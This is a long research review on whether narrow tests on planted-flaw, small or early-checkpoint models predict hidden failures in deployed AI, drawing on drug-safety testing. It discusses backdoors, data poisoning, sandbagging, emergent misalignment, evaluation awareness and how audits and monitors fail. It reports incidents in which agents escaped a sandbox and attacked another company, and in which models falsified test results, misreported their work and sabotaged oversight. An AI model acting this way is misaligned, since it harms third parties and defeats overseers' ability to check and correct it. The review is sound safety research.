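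Suppose a drug causes a Hy's law case in 1 in 1,000 patients, and 10% of those patients die, so it kills 1 in 10,000. In trials with 3,000 patients, there is a 95% chance of at least one Hy's law case but only a 26% chance of at least one death. Doctors will therefore probably get a warning if they look for Hy's law cases, but not if they count only deaths.

Finding no Hy's law cases also puts a tighter limit on the death rate than finding no deaths. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients die, the death rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If there are no Hy's law cases among them, the rate of such cases is probably below 1 in 1,000, so if 10% of such cases are fatal, the death rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

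The 10% figure is only a rough guide. *Refinement of Hy Law Using the Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Database* (2024) points out that the law doesn't specify when doctors should take the blood tests or exactly which injuries count, and compares four versions of it. If the true death rate among Hy's law cases were 30%, the limit in the example would rise to 3 in 10,000.

People can use Hy's law without knowing the mechanism, which makes it attractive for AI. But like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, it works only if there are near-failures to count.

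### How well animal results carry over to people

Drug developers can use animal studies to look for many kinds of harm without knowing the mechanism, but results in animals don't always carry over to people. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) summarises several earlier comparisons. In one of these, a study of 182 drugs by Monticello and colleagues, 43% of positive animal results and 86% of negative ones matched the results in people.

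How well animal results match human results also seems to depend on which drugs researchers choose and how they compare the results. Olson and colleagues studied 150 drugs and found that more than 80% of the harmful effects on the human heart and circulation had also appeared in animals. Tamaki and colleagues put the figure below 30% for 142 drugs approved in Japan.

Liu and Fan combined two databases to compare results for 7,565 drugs in people and five animal species. For each harmful effect, they checked whether drugs that caused it in animals were more likely to cause it in people. They found a statistically significant link for 850 effects. They also looked for links between different but related effects, such as those that might share a biological cause, and found another 2,833.

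The second result matters for narrow tests because a warning sign need not resemble the harm it predicts. Comparing only the same effect in animals and people would miss these links. But with so many possible pairs of effects, researchers need data on a very large number of drugs to tell real links from coincidences, and Liu and Fan had to correct their statistics for the many comparisons.

Their study is less informative about very rare harms because they excluded reports made after a drug went on sale, when such harms often come to light. They also kept only drugs with at least one reported harmful effect in both animals and people, and generally had to assume that unreported effects didn't occur.

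### Five conditions for a useful early test

The history of torsades testing suggests five conditions that make a small early test useful. AI developers could get closer to meeting some of them through effort alone, for example by collecting more known failures and sharing incident reports. But they can't create a shared mechanism if different dangerous behaviours have different causes.

Exposure is also harder to define for a model. Drug developers can compare a drug's concentration in the blood directly with the result of the hERG assay. The closest equivalent for a backdoor is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, which a tester can't estimate without knowing the trigger.

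AI developers do have some advantages over drug developers. They can copy a model and run experiments on it that would be unethical on a patient, and they can replay recorded conversations after a failure.

| Condition | Drugs that may cause torsades | AI models that may have hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| A shared mechanism | All ten withdrawn drugs blocked the hERG channel. | Many backdoors with fixed triggers leave similar traces, but no mechanism is known to be common to hidden failures in general. |
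| A reference set of known failures | Researchers can use drugs with a long record in patients. | Researchers have thousands of models with planted trojans, but far fewer confirmed failures from ordinary training. |
| A stable test object | The molecule stays the same from the laboratory to the patient, although the body may turn it into other substances. | Further training changes the weights, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. |
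| A known exposure | Doctors can measure the drug's concentration in the blood. | Developers can count prompts, but not how many will contain an unknown trigger. |
| Feedback after release | Doctors report suspected cases, and public databases list drugs known to cause torsades. | Developers can record and replay conversations, but may not recognise a harmful answer, such as code with a subtle security flaw. |

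## Do planted failures resemble those that arise on their own?

Laboratories can check the hERG assay against drugs that have already harmed people, but AI developers have few natural failures to check their tests against. Nearly every detection figure therefore comes from models in which researchers planted the flaw. These figures include the defection probes' ROC-AUC of 0.99, the perfect scores in TrojAI and the 36 of 41 models that Microsoft's scanner flagged. The forecasting studies are the main exception, because they measured unwanted answers from ordinary models.

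Anyone who looks for hidden behaviour in a model's internals has to assume that natural failures leave patterns similar to those of planted ones. A sceptic can accept all the published scores and still argue that the tests detect traces of the planting rather than the failure itself. For staged testing, the disagreement is about what share of natural failures the scanner catches. In the earlier repository example, 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor before screening, and about 1 in 8,200 of the cleared models did afterwards. If the scanner caught only 30% of natural failures, 1 in 1,400 cleared models would still have one, and screening would hardly be worth the trouble.

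Planted failures could be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so they could mislead researchers about how well a test works. Researchers often train a flaw into a model with thousands of very similar examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. But they may also train the model to hide the flaw, which would make it harder to find.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most trojans in TrojAI worked almost every time. A natural failure is unlikely to be that reliable, so it matters whether detectors still work on weaker trojans. NIST had trained some models whose trojans fell short of its standard and had left them out of the competition. The programme's evaluators ran the teams' detectors on these models, and Reese and colleagues report the results.

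In the question-answering round of August 2023, trojaned models had to score above 0.75 F1 on both ordinary questions and triggered ones, where the expected answer was the one the attacker had chosen. F1 here measures how closely a model's answers match the expected ones. The rejected models met the standard on ordinary questions, but on triggered ones most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators tested every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and the detectors that did best on strong trojans did not lose noticeably more than the rest. This is a small loss given how much weaker the trojans were, though a fall of 0.05 still matters for a good detector, since one that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 ranks twice as many pairs of models wrongly.

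The language-model round of April 2024 required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger in a model, but the evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger fell below that. They ran each team's best detector on these 12 models. Four of the detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the strong trojans, but their results on the weaker ones varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

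Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and a trigger that worked 94% of the time would have counted as weak. Still, the result shows that a perfect score can depend on how well the model learned the backdoor. This may be because some of the best detectors in this round looked for memorised text, and a model that learned a backdoor poorly may also have memorised less of that text.

These trojans were weak, but they were not rare in the way catastrophic failures can be. A trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten prompts that contain it. The study provides no evidence about behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers. Attack success rate also doesn't measure how often the trigger appears in real use. Nobody intended these trojans to be weak, but they came from the same kind of poisoned training as the others.

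### Natural trojans in image and language models

Natural trojans arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches. It may then label a military base as a school if the base has a pitch, and an enemy who discovered this could build a pitch to cause the error.

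TrojAI's evaluators started looking for natural trojans because of false alarms. If several teams' detectors wrongly flagged the same clean model, it might have a real weakness that nobody had planted. Across the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. These models tended to have more adversarial training, which for a classifier means training on inputs slightly altered to fool it. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, although NIST had used 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the evaluators could not say whether the models had real weaknesses or were just unusual enough to confuse the detectors.

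A more direct study used models that classify traffic signs. The evaluators searched for patches that would make clean and trojaned models misread signs in a consistent way. In trojaned models, they sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. However, none of the remaining small patches on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise rarely worked, so the weakness depended on a particular pattern.

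Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" from natural weaknesses. This difference means that natural trojans probably did not distort the TrojAI scores, but it also makes those scores less useful for predicting how well a detector would find natural failures. Some detectors, such as those with the Ex-Ray filter, are designed to discard natural weaknesses.

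The patch study could find only weaknesses that look like planted triggers, and natural ones might look very different. In a separate exploratory study, the evaluators trained a classifier on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site, then checked whether its errors depended on details that should be irrelevant, such as cloud cover and the month. For military facilities, the error rate was significantly different in images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning, an hour few testers would have thought to try. But the evaluators tried many time windows and kept the one with the strongest effect. Images from that hour may also differ in other ways, so the hour itself may not be the cause.

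The final report also has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but the evaluators found hardly any earlier work on the subject, so they studied planted triggers in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 instead, as groundwork. In the Gemma models, a trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in a clean one. TrojAI therefore has no detection result for a natural trojan in a language model, even though it has 19,264 models.

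### How the planting method changes the result

If tests detect the planting more than the flaw, their scores should change when researchers plant the same flaw in a different way. TrojAI's results had already suggested this, since its probes did better on trojans whose response came immediately after the trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale with model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B.

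The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations that showed it, and in others by training on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

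An auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over all the tools the researchers tried, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours.

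The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues a piece of raw text | about 35% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
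| Prefilling, where the tester writes the start of the model's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool owed much of its success to the way the researchers had planted the behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on models that had been trained on documents about their own flaw and had the weaker training against confession. Text completion tends to make a model produce more text like its training documents, which can reveal the flaw. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar effect. But on the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent less successful.

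Tools that read or change activations followed the same pattern. On the easiest models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. Sometimes the agent failed to follow up a useful clue from a tool. For example, one model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same tool.

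Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural flaws, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. Their evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a study of 33 model organisms that had learned false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word, among other things. The difference between a model's activations before and after such training can reveal what the training was about, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually during general training might leave no such concentrated trace, and there might be no earlier version without the flaw to compare against.

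*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) suggests that researchers can avoid leaving these traces. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. They trained the models only to choose the biased answer, without showing them how to reason towards it. When they compared activations in much the same way as Minder and colleagues, they found almost no sign of the bias, except in models whose training also included general chat data.

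Wang and colleagues then had another AI model audit 163 of these organisms. When the auditor could only ask questions and read the answers, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often an organism mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A model that cites the patient's race as a reason for a low dose has practically given the auditor the answer. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between the biases, as racial bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. Still, a high audit score may mainly show that the organisms mention their flaw, which a model with a natural flaw could do much less often.

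Poor planting can also make a test look worse than it is. Another research group had released small models that followed a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car and were trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When Wang and colleagues asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. An auditor would learn little from questioning such a model, even though nobody had trained it to keep a secret. In a separate set of 19 organisms, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues stress that such links are only correlations.

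### Auditing games with human teams

AuditBench built on auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without knowing how the first team trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a planted tendency to exploit errors in how training rewarded the model. AuditBench replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the audits cheaply.

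A later game was much harder for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a team could detect models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

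The game may have been harder than a search for accidental underperformance would be. The planting team was trying to win and gave the harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion. It also trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to write out a plan that auditors could read. A model that developed the same behaviour by itself might reason about it openly. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' attempts. They had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they could not estimate how often any method works.

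### A narrow test tried on both kinds of failure

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published results for a test that they had tried on both planted and natural behaviours. The tester has to name the behaviour but doesn't need to know its trigger. The test has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, without any trigger.
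2. Train the model on them briefly, but change only a small random share of its trainable weights, such as 5%.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide this by the result from changing all the trainable weights.
4. Repeat the process with a similar model that should lack the behaviour, or with other behaviours that the first model should lack.

A model that already behaves this way in some hidden situation should need only a small change to do so everywhere, while a model that has to learn the behaviour from scratch should need more training or changes to more weights.

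The planted behaviours included leaving out safety warnings when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from clean ones, but limited training distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven from 13 using a preregistered check of how clearly each model showed its behaviour, so the result doesn't cover models with subtler behaviours.

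The natural behaviours were less dangerous than the failures that worry safety researchers, but nobody had planted them. Google's Gemma 3 model expresses what looks like emotional distress after several rounds of conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. With 5% of the trainable weights, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of the level seen after full training. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs stayed at zero, and an earlier large search had found no prompts that produced either in Qwen.

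This is the most direct evidence so far that a test developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones, but there are only two natural cases, and the researchers knew about both in advance. Safety training also discourages models from recommending hard drugs or abusing users, so Qwen may have resisted learning to do either for reasons unrelated to hidden behaviour. This objection doesn't apply to Gemma's comparison behaviours, which were answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds.

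A tester would also have to decide how many weights to change. In one experiment, getting Gemma to show distress fully required changing 15% to 25% of its trainable weights, while 5% was enough in another. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a far more serious natural failure. In August, after an independent investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. In the same month, AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

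Neither failure seems to have been rare under the conditions in which it occurred. AISI reports unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, and at that rate 35 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack was higher, at 58%. But those agents were in contact with each other, so the incident is closer to one trial than to 1,200, and someone who tested one agent at a time might have seen nothing unusual.

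A scanner that looks for a fixed string would probably not have predicted either failure, because nothing suggests that a particular phrase triggered them. The Hugging Face attack seems to have depended on a difficult task, a way out of the sandbox and perhaps contact with other agents. Forecasting from a small sample could have helped with the failure AISI saw, but that failure was so common that simple counting would have been enough.

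The best candidate is probably a honeypot test that recreates those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of OpenAI's honeypot tests, which suggests a narrow behavioural test can easily expose a tendency to attack surrounding systems if someone thinks to run it. But OpenAI published that result after the attack, when it was much clearer what to look for. Predicting the Hugging Face incident might also have required running many agents together and letting them communicate.

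Limited training could in principle have given a warning without recreating the situation. A tester would train the model on blatant examples of agents going beyond their task, then check whether it learned this behaviour faster than comparable ones. But Kane and colleagues tested the method on written answers from models with at most 35 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether it would work for long tasks in which a model uses tools.

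The incidents are only weak evidence that natural failures, unlike planted ones, depend on situations rather than passwords, because an attack on another company is hard to overlook. A model that occasionally writes subtly insecure code in response to some odd detail could be in use today without anyone noticing, and it would resemble a sleeper agent much more closely than the models in those incidents do.

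### A reference collection of natural failures

Researchers could answer much of this question with a collection of models that have confirmed natural failures. For each failure, they would need the model's weights from before the developer fixed it, a record of when and how often it occurred, and a similar model without it. They could then test whether a method that finds planted failures also finds natural ones.

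The collection could be useful without being huge. Suppose a test catches 88% of planted failures but only 15 of 30 natural ones. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to natural failures would run from about 31% to 69%, entirely below 88%. Measuring the false-alarm rate would take more work because it requires many more clean models.

Testers should commit to a method before they see the collection of natural failures, including the prompts, the threshold for a flag and, for limited training, the share of weights to change. Otherwise they could try many settings and report only the one that happened to work. TrojAI's secret test sets are a good example to follow. An independent body could keep the natural failures secret, run each test once and publish the result, good or bad.

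The most valuable models would be hard to obtain. OpenAI is unlikely to share the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could run other researchers' tests on them or let the assessors who work inside the company do so.

A collection of known failures would also over-represent those that are easy to find, because it would contain only failures that somebody has already found. To reduce this bias, testers could run their tests on new models before release, seal the predictions, and open them a year or two later, when users and investigators have had time to discover what the models do.

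## Does a test on a small or unfinished model hold for the system in use?

Even a test that reliably found natural failures would usually be run on something other than the finished product. The model may have a hundredth of the final number of parameters or be halfway through training, and early testers almost always give it test prompts instead of real work. Any of these differences can keep a result from holding for the system in use.

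### Poisoned documents and model size

Model size makes surprisingly little difference to one kind of failure, a backdoor learned from poisoned training documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

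In the main comparison, the attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. Larger models normally train on more data, and here every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

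A 600-million-parameter model can learn the same backdoor as one with 13 billion, so testing the small model could reveal a backdoor in the large one, but only if both train on the same poisoned documents. At 20 tokens per parameter, the small model would train on 12 billion tokens and the large one on 260 billion. If the small model's data were a random sample of the large model's, it would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents. The small model would then almost certainly have no backdoor to find, although the large one would. To avoid this, a developer would have to train the small model on far more data than is usual for its size, and Souly and colleagues tested only up to twice the usual amount.

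How easily a model learns a backdoor is also separate from how easily a test finds it. Weight analysis gets less reliable as models grow, and ARC compared its methods for estimating low probabilities only on tiny transformers. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, but a later replication did not find this pattern.

### A failure that may appear only in large models

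Some failures may not occur in small models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the insecure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun", while the secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship".

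A grading model scored every completion from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code copy did in each of two training runs.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | not significant | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | not significant | 2.29 |
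| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | not significant | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no effect | no effect |

Only the first two models showed the effect both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who tested the training data on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that the data was harmless. Extrapolating from several small models might not have helped either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones seemed slightly less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

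However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models across 13 training datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Small models can also show the effect strongly with suitable training data. Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because the experiments are noisy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's five affected models showed the effect in only one of two runs. Their correlation with model size also depends on a handful of very large models. It's reasonable to treat misalignment in a small model as a warning about a larger one, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, especially if it comes from a single run.

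### Karnofsky's lab mice

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives a more general reason to distrust tests that find no problems in weak systems. A model that can't deceive its supervisors will look honest in every test, whatever a more capable model would do. Karnofsky calls this the "lab mice problem" because it resembles trying to study human medicine by experimenting only on mice.

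He expected the problem to be temporary, since researchers would eventually have models capable enough to study directly. But he worried that by then companies might be copying those models and putting them to work faster than anyone could study them. He therefore supported deliberately training models to show early versions of the dangerous behaviour.

Researchers no longer need to imagine a deceptive frontier model, since OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. But testing a small model as a cheap substitute for a large one can still mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of OpenAI's honeypot tests, while a small model that can't hack would pass them all.

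A tester can partly guard against this by first telling the small model to carry out the attack. If it can't, its clean record on the honeypots is uninformative. This check doesn't help with abilities that the developer hasn't thought of or that appear only when a model can plan over a long task.

### Misalignment that appears late in training

An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, is usually more like the final product than a separate small model. But it can still be misleading, because a behaviour may appear only near the end of training.

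Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning runs of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 without becoming significantly more misaligned than the secure-code copy. Its alignment then got sharply worse. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last clean checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average.

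Schreiber and Goldstein present this as a way to prevent the problem, since a developer can stop training once the model has learned most of the task. But it also means that a model can learn nearly all of the harmful training data and still pass an early test. "Clean" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so the change may have started before the test could detect it.

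An early positive result can be wrong too. Souly and colleagues gave an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean data, and the backdoor that weakened fastest at the start was not the weakest later. The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

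### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

If misalignment shows up late in a model's answers, it might show up earlier in its activations. The best-known evidence for this comes from a team at OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the internal change behind the effect in GPT-4o:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, which gave 2.1 million features.
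2. They fine-tuned nine copies of the model on obviously bad answers, each on a different subject, such as health or car repair. They then ran the original and the copies on 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations in turn, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

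The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. How much its activation rose also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

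Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad examples in the training data, keeping the total at 6,000. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score, measured from the model's answers, was still 0%. The score rose above zero once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The feature rose before the behavioural score only in the sense that it took less bad data to raise it. Each point in the experiment was a separate model that had finished fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that, within a single training run, the feature rises before misaligned answers begin.

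The model trained on 5% bad data never became misaligned by the researchers' measure, so a strict scorer would count its raised feature as a false alarm. It is a true warning only if the model has a fault that the 44 prompts did not reveal, or if the developer plans to add more data of the same kind.

Another experiment makes the first possibility more plausible. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked its work. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparable model that didn't cheat. Other tests found real faults that the main test missed. The cheating model more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have, and more often sabotaged human oversight.

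Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour looked like and had prompts that brought it out. They were comparing models before and after a short round of training, where a large internal change is easy to spot. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance among the other 99.

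### Attempts to repeat the result in 2026

Later work supports the claim that features like this one control the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting a single feature in a misaligned model almost restored its normal behaviour.

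A developer would want to choose the feature before anything goes wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that this may be possible. The researchers extracted a set of persona directions from a model before creating any misaligned version of it, whereas Wang and colleagues had needed misaligned models to find theirs. The 2026 study used random directions as controls.

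A different internal warning sign proved unreliable in a later study. Turner and colleagues had reported that the weight changes during fine-tuning turn sharply in a new direction around the time a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same turn in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model while training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw a turn at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in the model's answers, and it did not reappear when they repeated the risky training.

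Rao and colleagues also found that a flaw in their data had produced a seemingly dramatic result. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Any internal sign that rises or falls with the data might also be responding to a trivial difference such as length.

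None of these studies establishes whether the toxic persona feature rises before misaligned answers do during training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists tracking internal and behavioural changes together throughout fine-tuning as future work. The closest thing to a working monitor is a method by Fierro and Roger, which compares a model's weight changes with a known "misalignment direction" during training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method has been shown to work only in models with 7 billion parameters, far below the size at which they saw consistent misalignment.

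### When a model recognises a test

Even a test on the finished model may not predict what happens in use, because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem", after the king whose daughters flatter him until he has given away his power. In the version of his essay on his site, Cold Takes, he compares it with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide.

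Evaluation awareness can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A test that a model rarely recognises at an early checkpoint may therefore be much easier for it to recognise by the end of training.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in several ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers would check or score it.

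| Measure | Standard tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy judged that it was a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning included metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour. The other rows are more worrying because they come from reasoning the model wrote while doing the task.

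Williams and colleagues tried to remove the cues by building tests from real conversations. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. All three measures in these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

Realistic testing is harder for agents, which act through tools, because a developer can't let an untested model delete real files or send real requests. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and read-only network access.

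### Why reading activations may help

Some interpretability researchers argue that a model's internal processing is harder to fake than its answers. If they are right, a mechanistic test should lose less reliability than a test of the model's answers when the model recognises the test. Karnofsky takes a similar view, although he also considers the possibility that an AI system could arrange its internals to mislead an inspector.

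Mechanistic tests can also miss failures. A defection probe gives low scores to a sleeper agent's prompts when they lack the trigger. Similarly, a probe may detect nothing in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A probe built from artificial prompts may also measure how artificial a prompt is.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes detect a stronger signal of evaluation awareness in larger models, in line with a power law. A small model may therefore fail to distinguish a test from ordinary work when its larger successor would. The title of *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) indicates that the layers carrying the signal also change with size, so a tester can't assume that the best layer to probe in a small model will also be best in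 a large one.

### Training against a test

When a model fails a test, the natural response is to train it until it passes. Karnofsky notes that if the model then seems less deceptive, it may have become more honest, become better at deceiving, or learned when it is likely to get caught. He calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping so well.

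Retraining a model until it passes a test can make the pass weaker evidence of safety, even if the model hasn't learned to hide its flaws. Suppose a test misses 20% of flawed models, and a developer retests a flawed model after each round of retraining, which leaves the flaw in place but changes the test result at random. The model has a 20% chance of passing the first test and a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, even though the test is no less accurate than before.

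Training a model to pass a test is much more likely than chance to make the test unreliable, because training favours any change that improves the score. Developers can also defeat an internal detector this way, if training changes the signal it reads but leaves the harmful behaviour intact.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests training on an internal signal. The researchers identified features that cause emergent misalignment, then penalised the model during fine-tuning if those features became more active. A strong penalty reduced misalignment by about 90% to 95%, but made the model moderately worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Misalignment returned when training went on for long enough. A developer who took the blocked features as proof that the model was safe could have missed this.

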